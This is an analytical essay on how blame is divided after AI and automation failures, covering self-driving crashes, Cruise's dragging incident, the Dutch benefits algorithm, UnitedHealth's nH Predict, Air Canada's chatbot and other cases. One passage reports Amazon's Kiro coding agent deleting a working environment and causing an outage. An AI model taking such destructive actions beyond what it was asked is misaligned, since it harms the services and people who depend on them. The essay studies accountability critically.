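A single probable cause can be only a small part of the lessons from a failure. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka describe a 2022 study by Carl Macrae, who used reports on a fatal crash between an autonomous vehicle and a pedestrian to identify 24 sources of risk, ranging from technology to organizational culture. They point out that Macrae could do this because public investigators had examined the crash, which is rare for AI incidents.

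The criminal case was much narrower. Elish recounts that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the driver. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished its work, prosecutors in Yavapai County said they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but did not explain their reasoning in any detail. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She fits Elish's description only in part, since she had a real duty and neglected it. But she was the only one to face criminal charges, even though the NTSB thought Uber's management had contributed to the crash in several ways.

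### Tesla's drivers

Vasquez was an employee on a test, whereas Tesla sold its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, to the public. Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from other traffic, but the driver must keep watching the road. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S using Autopilot drove into the side of a truck that was crossing the highway. The crash killed the car's owner, Joshua Brown.

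Two federal agencies reached different conclusions. In January 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, closed its investigation without finding a defect. Its investigators noted that the emergency braking systems of the time were not designed for crossing traffic, and that an attentive driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. In September 2017, the NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing cause, because it let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

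The agencies mostly agreed on the facts. NHTSA was looking for a defect that would justify a recall, and a system that worked as Tesla had specified did not appear to have one. The NTSB wanted to know why Brown had stopped paying attention, and Tesla's specification was a possible cause.

Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of science policy, studied how institutions interpreted the crash. According to Richards and colleagues, he examined the language of public reporting to find out what people had learned and ignored, and described society's way of making sense of new technology as haphazard. Elish summarizes him as saying that both Tesla and the NTSB pushed responsibility onto drivers, and that developers of self-driving cars have commonly blamed human shortcomings. That seems right about Tesla but is a little hard on the NTSB, which did ask why the design allowed such long inattention, although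 it too put the human failures first.

A jury had to resolve the same disagreement by dividing the blame into percentages after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he suffered severe injuries.

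Much of the evidence favored Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted before trial. McGee admitted that he had not been looking, that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, and that he knew it was his job to stop at signs. He was pressing the accelerator, and about a minute before the crash the car had displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have been just as distracted without Autopilot.

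But Tesla had known for some time how McGee drove. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car locked him out of Autopilot for inattention. He had often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet its software allowed it on a two-lane county road. Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it did not warn McGee about them or apply its emergency brakes.

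McGee's foot on the accelerator did not settle the matter. Both sides accepted that Autopilot stays on when the driver presses the pedal as lightly as he did, but they disagreed about whether it could still brake. It is much easier to say who had control in a later crash in Texas, where the driver of a Model 3 pressed the pedal all the way down and drove into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported the NTSB's finding that pressing the pedal that far had overridden Autopilot.

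In August 2025 the Miami jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. McGee had settled earlier and was not a defendant. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that it mattered that the victims were bystanders. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67 percent at fault would have collected nothing from the manufacturer.

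Jurors can recognize more than one cause by assigning percentages of fault, but engineers can't tell from those percentages what to fix. The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked for hazards outside its lane. In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla reply that none of these features was standard in 2019, that under Florida law a product is judged by the knowledge of its time, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for hazards that aren't there. They also warn that such verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features at all. The objection about braking is serious, but it applies much less to restricting where Autopilot can run, which Tesla already asked drivers to do in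 its manual.

Tesla maintains that McGee alone was to blame. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

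Electrek, a trade publication openly critical of Tesla in this case, adds that the trial judge sanctioned the company in October 2025. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher then recovered it. Without such data, a driver's apology to the police can easily become the whole explanation.

### How the public divides blame

Jurors bring ordinary intuitions about blame with them, and psychologists have tested those intuitions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* presents an experiment that Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues published in 2020. Participants read about crashes that killed a pedestrian and judged how much blame each of the car's two drivers deserved. One driver controlled the car and the other could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. In some versions only one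 driver made a mistake, for example by overriding a correct decision. In others, the driver in control made a mistake and the other failed to step in.

When only one driver had erred, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less. In most of the crashes in this section, both the software and the human missed the hazard. Rahwan concluded that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore the carmakers, and that regulators might need to set safety standards instead of leaving them to juries.

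The Benavides verdict only partly supports that prediction. The jurors assigned more of the blame to the human, but they also held Tesla responsible. Participants in an experiment read a short description of a car, whereas these jurors heard how Tesla had designed and marketed one and what the company had recorded about the driver. They might well have blamed the software less if they had known only what it did in the last few seconds.

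In *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) compared an automated vehicle with a human driver who made the same kind of mistake. Across two studies, participants blamed both less when the situation was difficult, but they blamed the automated vehicle more than the human, even in situations that are harder for a machine. So the leniency toward machines that Awad and colleagues found seems to depend on having a human in the car to share the blame. If so, a company that keeps a human supervisor gains some protection from blame, even if the human adds little safety.

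### Companies that named a person

Companies have given similar explanations for chatbots and coding agents, usually within days and with no outside investigator to check them. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Users induced it to post racist and pro-Hitler messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote two days later that some users had carried out a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability. He also apologized and took full responsibility for Microsoft's failure to foresee this.

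Lee did not explain what the vulnerability was. Some of the worst messages came from a command that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, which an engineer could remove. Tay seems to have composed others itself, which would suggest a problem in its training or in how it used earlier conversations. Lee's post did not make clear how much each of these had contributed, or which of them Microsoft intended to fix. Users controlled what they typed, and many knew what they were doing, but Microsoft had decided that strangers' messages could shape what Tay posted in public.

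xAI blamed an insider when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025. It said that someone had made an unauthorized modification to the system prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May, and had circumvented its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These are sensible changes, and they go further than correcting one employee. Still, xAI did not say who had made the modification, why, or how that person had managed to bypass the review.

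This was also the second such explanation in three months. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder attributed it to an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI. One rogue employee is a plausible cause, but a second so soon suggests that the weakness was in how xAI controlled its prompts. The new controls did not prevent a worse episode in July, when Grok praised Hitler.

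Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, is much like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon engineers had let Kiro change a system in mid-December, and that the agent had decided to delete the environment and rebuild it. This interrupted part of Amazon's cloud business for 13 hours. Amazon answered that the cause was "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through a manual action. It called the involvement of AI a coincidence and emphasized that the interruption had affected a single service in one region.

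Amazon's point about permissions is a good one, because narrower access would have stopped either a person or an agent from deleting the environment. Amazon said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. But permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. Amazon did not explain why Kiro chose to delete a working environment, whether the engineer had seen and approved that step, or how often the agent proposes something similar. Its comparison with a manual action holds only if an engineer doing the same task would have been about as likely to delete everything, and Amazon offered no evidence for that. Without those answers, it is hard to judge how much control, knowledge or time the engineer had. Amazon had also built Kiro, run the service and given the engineer those permissions, so the failure was still Amazon's even if it was "user error".

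## Blaming the organization

Blaming Amazon rather than its engineer for the Kiro interruption still leaves open who at Amazon did what. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the same difficulty in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He observed that many officials contribute in many ways to a state's decisions, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. An AI system can pass through at least as many hands, since one company may train the model, another may write the software around it, and managers and lawyers at a third may decide how to use it.

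Thompson thought the two usual solutions distort responsibility. Under hierarchical responsibility, the person at the top answers for everything, even what subordinates hid, while under collective responsibility everyone answers, even those who objected. He preferred personal responsibility, which depends on whether someone's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely. Officials may offer the familiar excuses that someone else would have signed the order anyway, or that nobody told them what it would do. An investigator with access to the documents can often check these claims.

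An investigator who blames an organization should identify the decisions that made the harm likely and the people with the authority to make or reverse them. The investigator should also establish what those people stood to gain, for instance by meeting a deadline or a savings target, and which warnings reached them. The NTSB did some of this for Uber's crash in Tempe. If the investigator cites only "poor safety culture", the organization can accept the blame without anyone in it having to do anything differently.

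### Two reports on one Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a majority-owned subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked too late, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it moved off again toward the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi was empty, so this time there was no human operator to blame for what it did.

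On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published the law firm's report the following January, with a redacted version of Exponent's report as an appendix.

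Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people, and found that over 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Executives were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision, and they kept showing journalists a clip that ended before the robotaxi reached the woman. Cruise's lawyers left a paralegal mainly responsible for the accident reports to NHTSA, and the first two reports omitted the dragging. The chief executive and chief operating officer disbanded the crisis team within a day.

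Quinn Emanuel attributed all this to poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and wrote that there was "no captain of the ship". This is a fairly good organizational finding by Thompson's standard, because it records who decided what and when they knew. The report is less convincing about intent. The firm found no proof that employees had set out to deceive regulators, and its argument was reasonable, since Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. But the firm interviewed no regulators and could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV.

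Law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that GM was also Quinn Emanuel's client, and that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, even though Cruise had finally told NHTSA about the dragging "at the urging of GM". Smith also concludes that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. Quinn Emanuel's evidence supports this conclusion, because it shows that Cruise had the full video and chose not to correct its first statement.

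GM's response to the scandal also made the investigation harder. Fortune (2024) reported that GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its staff. According to notes from an earlier internal review, one remote operator in Arizona had seen the woman on the robotaxi's hood and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators only after the layoffs. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

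Exponent instead examined what the car had detected and why it moved. Before the first collision, the software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a crash. But it checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently, and it did not start braking until a quarter of a second before the robotaxi hit her.

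The car's response depended on her position. Its lidar sensors detected only one of her legs, which was bent out toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but Cruise had programmed a milder response to side impacts, which was to stop in the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this, so the car pulled over. The software never detected that a person was underneath, and the car stopped only because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

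Exponent named the false detection of a side impact as the root cause of the dragging and the map error as a contributing factor. It found no hardware failure or software fault, which means that the parts worked as Cruise had designed them, but the design could not cope with a person under the car. Leveson's theory allows for accidents in which every part works as designed.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reads the two reports together and points out several things that neither firm emphasized. While the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. Koopman also argues that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her.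 Exponent doubted this, even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But by Exponent's own calculation, braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have been enough, and the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did.

Koopman mainly criticizes both firms, Quinn Emanuel and Exponent, for leaving out safety engineering. Quinn Emanuel wrote that people with technical expertise should evaluate the safety of Cruise's cars. Exponent had that expertise but excluded Cruise's overall safety systems, culture and technology from its review. As a result, neither firm explained why Cruise let a car that had just hit a person drive off before anyone had checked. In a second paper, Koopman (2024) argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for a remote operator's approval, or by keeping a safety driver on board.

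It would have been useful to know who at Cruise approved the rule for side impacts, how the company had tested it, and whether the hurry to run cars without drivers had influenced the choice. These questions are about the organization, but nobody can ask them without first understanding the software. Quinn Emanuel's findings depend so little on how the software worked that they would read almost the same if a jammed accelerator had caused the dragging.

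The remedies were likewise divided between the organization and the software. Quinn Emanuel recommended new leadership, training, a better crisis team and closer relations with regulators. Cruise accepted all the recommendations and announced that nine people had left in December, in addition to the chief executive and two other senior managers. It had already changed the software and filed a recall in November, based on its own analysis. As at Uber, the engineers corrected the fault without waiting for the official account.

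Engineers elsewhere learned much less. Cruise blacked out most of what Exponent wrote about how the software detects and classifies a collision, and Smith notes that the company concealed even the number of cameras. Such details might have helped other robotaxi companies check whether their cars could make the same mistake. Publishing them would hardly have hurt Cruise in the long run, since GM eventually shut it down (Bauranov, 2026, *Crash Course for Robotaxis*).

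### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that, over several years, the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly on low incomes, of cheating on childcare benefits. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. A parliamentary committee had concluded that the authorities violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet accepted this conclusion. A second committee then investigated why the scandal had happened. Its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("blind to people and the law"), blames the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts.

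The committee blamed the law first. Officials and judges read it as all or nothing, so a parent who forgot a signature could lose the whole benefit and have to repay what she had already received, sometimes more than €100,000. For a time, the benefits office had instructions to assume intent or gross negligence whenever someone owed more than €3,000. Parents placed in that category could not get a repayment plan suited to their income.

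The committee also documented the incentives. The benefits office had agreed to bring in €25 million a year through its work against fraud. When it was about to miss that target, it put another 2,000 claimants through intensive checks, with staff taken from the department that handled objections. The district court in Rotterdam gave warning by repeatedly departing from the all-or-nothing reading, but the highest administrative court overturned those rulings every time and changed its position only in October 2019.

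Few AI failures have received such a thorough organizational account. The committee wrote that it had looked more for reasons than for guilt, but it insisted that the events resulted from choices that individuals could have made differently. Thompson would probably agree with that, but he might have been warier of the main conclusion, that all three branches of the state failed, because it comes close to assigning collective responsibility.

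Under the law, an accusation could ruin a family. From 2013 to 2019, a risk classification model helped the office choose whom to check by scoring applications so that staff could examine the riskiest by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm, meaning one that changes how it works through experience, without people programming each change. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported Amnesty's finding that one of the model's categories was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Amnesty concluded that racial profiling was part of the design. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority had already investigated the tax authority's use of nationality and judged a fraud team's searches by nationality to be discriminatory.

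The parliamentary committee spent about twelve pages on the model and found serious problems. The office had meant the model to catch incorrect applications but used it to look for fraud, although the model could not distinguish between the two. Nobody had tested whether its indicators, which included nationality until October 2018, were valid or reliable. The committee also found a feedback loop. When officials check one group more often, they record more errors in that group, and a model trained on those records then gives similar people higher scores. People of foreign origin, people on low incomes and single mothers repeatedly came under scrutiny.

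Dropping nationality may not have solved this. The model also used postcode area and single parenthood, and Amnesty warns that a postcode can seem neutral but act as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity. To find out how much difference the change made, an investigator would have to score the same applications with and without the suspect indicators and compare the people selected, because legislation and minutes don't contain that information.

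The benefits office would still have ruined families if it had run a fair model under the same law, though it would have selected them more evenly. So the committee was probably right to put the law first. But a more lenient law would not have corrected the model, and officials could build the next model with the same feedback loop.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a program averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and demanded repayment where the result didn't match what they had reported. Amnesty International says the scheme issued erroneous debts indiscriminately. Because the program followed a written rule rather than a trained model, the royal commission that reported in 2023 could examine the whole mechanism, and it traced the rule to the ministers and officials who had adopted and defended it.

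### UnitedHealth's human reviewers

The organizations in the Cruise and Dutch cases eventually accepted blame, but the American health insurer UnitedHealth has not. In 2023, families of patients who had died sued it over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. The patients had been on Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance for older Americans. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) summarizes the dispute. The families allege that nH Predict led to the denial of care that doctors had approved, and that UnitedHealth knew the algorithm was wrong 90 percent of the time but counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth replies that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

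The 90 percent figure comes from denials that were overturned on appeal. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the algorithm was wrong overall.

UnitedHealth's defense also has a weakness, because a reviewer who signs every decision may still have little say in it. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm predicted. If so, the reviewers had formal authority but a strong reason not to use it. The company could support its position by showing how often reviewers departed from the prediction and what happened to those who did.

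In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims but allowed those for breach of contract. These depend largely on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Killoran and Park described the case as ongoing in April 2026. Even a clear verdict might reveal little about nH Predict itself, because a court can decide who made the decisions without finding out why the predictions were wrong, or for which patients.

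Killoran and Park, who work at a Canadian business school, use the case to defend people who blame the algorithm. Scholars have usually dismissed this as scapegoating, because it shields the executives and engineers who made the choices. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, but they think the public's complaints contain evidence about what failed. They distinguish three kinds:

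| Complaint | Example | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The system is not transparent enough |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The design took authority away from people |
| Condemnation | "The system put lives at risk" | Design, training or deployment allowed something people find unacceptable |

This is a sensible way to take complaints seriously, and diminished control describes the central question about UnitedHealth's reviewers well. But the article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether the kind of complaint predicts the kind of failure. Most of what patients know comes from a letter or a news story. A family that has lost a relative could easily make all three complaints at once, and the investigator still wouldn't know where to begin.

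### Investigating the organization and the system together

Investigators who concentrate on organizations find causes they would miss by studying an operator, such as a savings target or a court that ignored its colleagues. They also have practical reasons not to examine the AI system itself. Lawyers and members of parliament know how to question witnesses and read emails, while examining a model takes engineers, data and the owner's permission. They then risk recommending better management of a system whose behavior nobody has explained.

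Carl Macrae tries to cover both in his study of the Uber crash. According to Richards and colleagues, his sources of risk are structural, organizational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or believed about the system) and cultural. Applying these categories to Cruise would have made it harder for the side-impact rule to slip between two reports. The rule is technological, the decision to run cars without a safety driver is organizational, and the belief that pulling over after a crash is safe is epistemic. An investigator would have had to consider how each affected the others.

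Macrae's list of 24 risks does not show which mattered most, and as Perrow warned, a single accident is not enough to determine that. Macrae also could not be more specific about the software than the public investigators had been.

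## Blaming the technology

People blamed computers for mistakes long before chatbots became common. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates and found that 83 percent attributed decisions or intentions to computers, and 21 percent consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The group was too small and narrow to represent the public, but these students knew better than most that programs are written by people.

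A year later, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were weakening accountability, by which she meant people coming forward to answer for harm that was their fault. She blamed this partly on the problem of many hands, and partly on software companies that claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. She also criticized programmers for calling bugs a natural hazard of any large system, which makes preventable errors look like bad luck, and warned that people who blame the computer tend to underestimate what humans contributed.

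Nissenbaum accepted that computers can cause harm. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is part of the causal explanation, but it intended nothing. On this view, an investigator can name a computer as a cause, as long as they also examine the role of the people who built and deployed it.

Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum et al. (2022) applied the argument to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They think the excuse of the inevitable bug has become more plausible, because a trained model is statistical and will make some errors however carefully its developers work. They imagine a system that detects tumors with 94 percent accuracy. When it misses one, the developers can call the miss a bug. If nobody accepts that, they can reply that the system is performing as promised, since they never claimed more than 94 percent. Both answers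 treat the error rate as a given, although people decided that 94 percent was good enough to release.

Developers can also blame chance. Training involves randomness, and Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the order of the training examples led to surprisingly different performance from a tumor-detection model. But a developer who knows this can train several models and compare them, so chance is only a partial excuse.

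These excuses don't always succeed. Many researchers developed training methods to correct for discrimination by algorithms rather than accept it as the unavoidable result of biased historical data. Cooper and colleagues take this as evidence that a profession can decide to stop tolerating a kind of error.

*It's much easier to hold computers accountable* takes nearly the opposite view to Nissenbaum's. Masley argues that outsiders can identify problems with a large company's application and pressure the company more easily than they can with anonymous people online, and that the application is easier to reprogram than a person. This is a fair point about ordinary software, but it is less true of a trained model, whose developer may see the bad behavior without knowing how to remove it.

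### Agency laundering

Sometimes an organization encourages people to blame the machine. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call this agency laundering, by analogy with mixing illegal cash into the takings of an honest business. By their definition, someone launders agency when all of the following hold:

1. She is morally responsible for some area of activity.
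2. She arranges for another process, person or entity to have a causal role in it.
3. She presents that process as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how much she herself caused.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for what happened.

In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She hands the decision to a committee that she knows will abolish it, then tells the subject's supporters that the committee decided.

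Their main example of laundering is Facebook. In 2017 the news organization ProPublica found that it could buy advertisements aimed at users labeled "Jew hater", a category that Facebook's software had generated from what people typed into their profiles. When the group proved too small for an effective advertisement, the software suggested other groups to add. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues consider this reply inadequate because it leaves out Facebook's decision to let the software run with so little human supervision.

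Some uses of algorithms fall outside the definition. In Wisconsin, a judge consulted a commercial risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis, but also gave independent reasons for the sentence. The state's supreme court allowed this, and barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues say nobody laundered agency in this case, because the judge still had to explain the sentence.

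The last condition is the hardest to apply because people can disagree about what a proper account would contain. Facebook, for example, promised to address the problem, and a sympathetic reader might think that was enough. Still, the definition helps readers of postmortems focus on what the organization did before the machine acted, such as how it described the system and how much supervision it paid for.

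### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame for what certain machines do. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual rule that someone who operates a machine according to its manual is responsible for the results, unless the machine departs from its specification, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. If a candle burns down your house in the ordinary way, you are at fault, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

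Matthias then argues that this rule fails for learning machines. People can fairly be held responsible only for what they could control, which includes knowing the relevant facts, and nobody can predict or control in detail what a learning machine will do. Because society cannot realistically give up such machines, he concludes that there will be a growing number of harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap. One of his examples is a robot dog that learns to gallop to save battery power and runs into a child.

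The claim that responsibility requires control has attracted the most direct criticism. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) reviews several replies. Strict liability laws already make some people pay for harm they could not have controlled, and some writers hold that engineers have a professional responsibility for dangerous products. But strict liability determines only who pays, so it addresses the legal part of Matthias's responsibility gap better than the moral part.

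Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, tries to fill the moral part of the gap too. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to shrug, and the parents are entitled to ask him for an explanation. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything right. When an autonomous lorry kills someone, its engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users might all meet this condition. On this view there is an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap, and the difficulty is dealing with so many.

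This distinction between answering and being guilty suits postmortems, since participants in a blameless postmortem explain what happened without confessing guilt. But Kiener allows the answer to be as short as saying that one did one's best and failed for reasons beyond one's control. Engineers who want to prevent the next accident need a much fuller explanation than that, even if it may be all a grieving family needs from a driver.

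Matthias's claim about prediction is partly right. Developers have to rely on tests to find out what a neural network does, and if it keeps learning in use, earlier tests may no longer apply. He also rejects statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97 percent of elevators run almost optimally does not guarantee that a particular one will. But responsibility seldom requires predicting a particular event. A toy manufacturer only needs to foresee that a fast, heavy robot might hit a child, not which child it will hit. Rubel and colleagues therefore look at the decision to sell the toy without fully testing it around toddlers. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that an elevator company might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers.

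This objection narrows the gap but does not eliminate it. A developer might test thoroughly, warn customers, and still encounter a kind of failure nobody had reason to expect, like the fatigue cracks in Downer's epistemic accident.

Matthias thinks society needs learning machines for traffic control, medical diagnosis and planetary exploration, because simpler programs cannot handle them. Johnson objects that the idea of a responsibility gap rests on false assumptions about how technology develops. People decide what to build and where to use it, and they can refuse a machine that nobody will answer for. Her objection seems strongest for individual uses, since a hospital may need a model that reads scans without needing one that acts on them unsupervised. Matthias later put more weight on the companies. The Irish Times' *Things happen every day for which no one is held responsible* (2023)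 reports his view that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A small claims case in Canada tested a crude version of the argument. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of when the ticket was issued, even if they had already traveled. It also linked to a page that said they could not apply after traveling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

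In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea because the chatbot is just part of the company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had also failed to explain why customers should trust one part of its site more than another. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

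So there was no responsibility gap here, at least in law. But this was an easy case, because Air Canada knew its own policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it. The tribunal could find ordinary carelessness without deciding what happens when a careful company deploys a system that fails unpredictably, which is the harder situation Matthias is concerned with.

The tribunal decided who was responsible without learning why the chatbot had failed, as could happen with UnitedHealth. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using. To fix the chatbot, an engineer would need to know whether the answer came from a badly written script or a trained model.

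### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, people blamed AI in several incompatible ways for a week of outages in the United States. On Monday 16 November, Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, told Fox News "I believe that it's the SI", using the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, reports that Mullin was relying on a contact in the technology industry whom he would not name. The contact theorized that programs that write code and repair themselves could overwhelm slower systems. In the same interview, Mullin said he was 98 percent certain that there had been no cyberattack and called the incidents unrelated. *Fortune* nevertheless ran the story under a headline about "rogue AI", although the word "rogue" is disputed and does not fit anything Mullin described.

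Two days later a different explanation appeared. AI models had reportedly found so many security flaws that organizations rushed to install repairs, which overwhelmed their systems. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report in The Washington Sun that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had privately given this account to members of Congress. The report relied on three unnamed people, and Stanciuc's outlet had not verified it. In *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, lends the account some support by linking botched repairs to the NSA and bank outages.

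The organizations' public explanations, which Lichtenberg and Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, collected, were much narrower:

| Outage | Public explanation | Reported link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email, 12 November | A bug introduced in July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity | Microsoft said AI agents were not to blame |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | A flood of network data destabilized old equipment, root cause still under investigation | None specific to this outage |
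| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug, which an FBI official traced to a release that day | Warner's office blamed botched repairs |
| NSA internal network, 17 November | No public cause | Warner's office blamed botched repairs |

By 18 November, it was fairly clear that officials and companies had found no sign of a cyberattack. The bank's explanation was compatible with Warner's, since a hurried fix can easily contain a bug. But nobody had shown publicly that the Chase release contained fixes for flaws that AI had found, that an AI system had written any of the faulty code, or that the outages shared a cause. The investigation of the grounded flights was still open.

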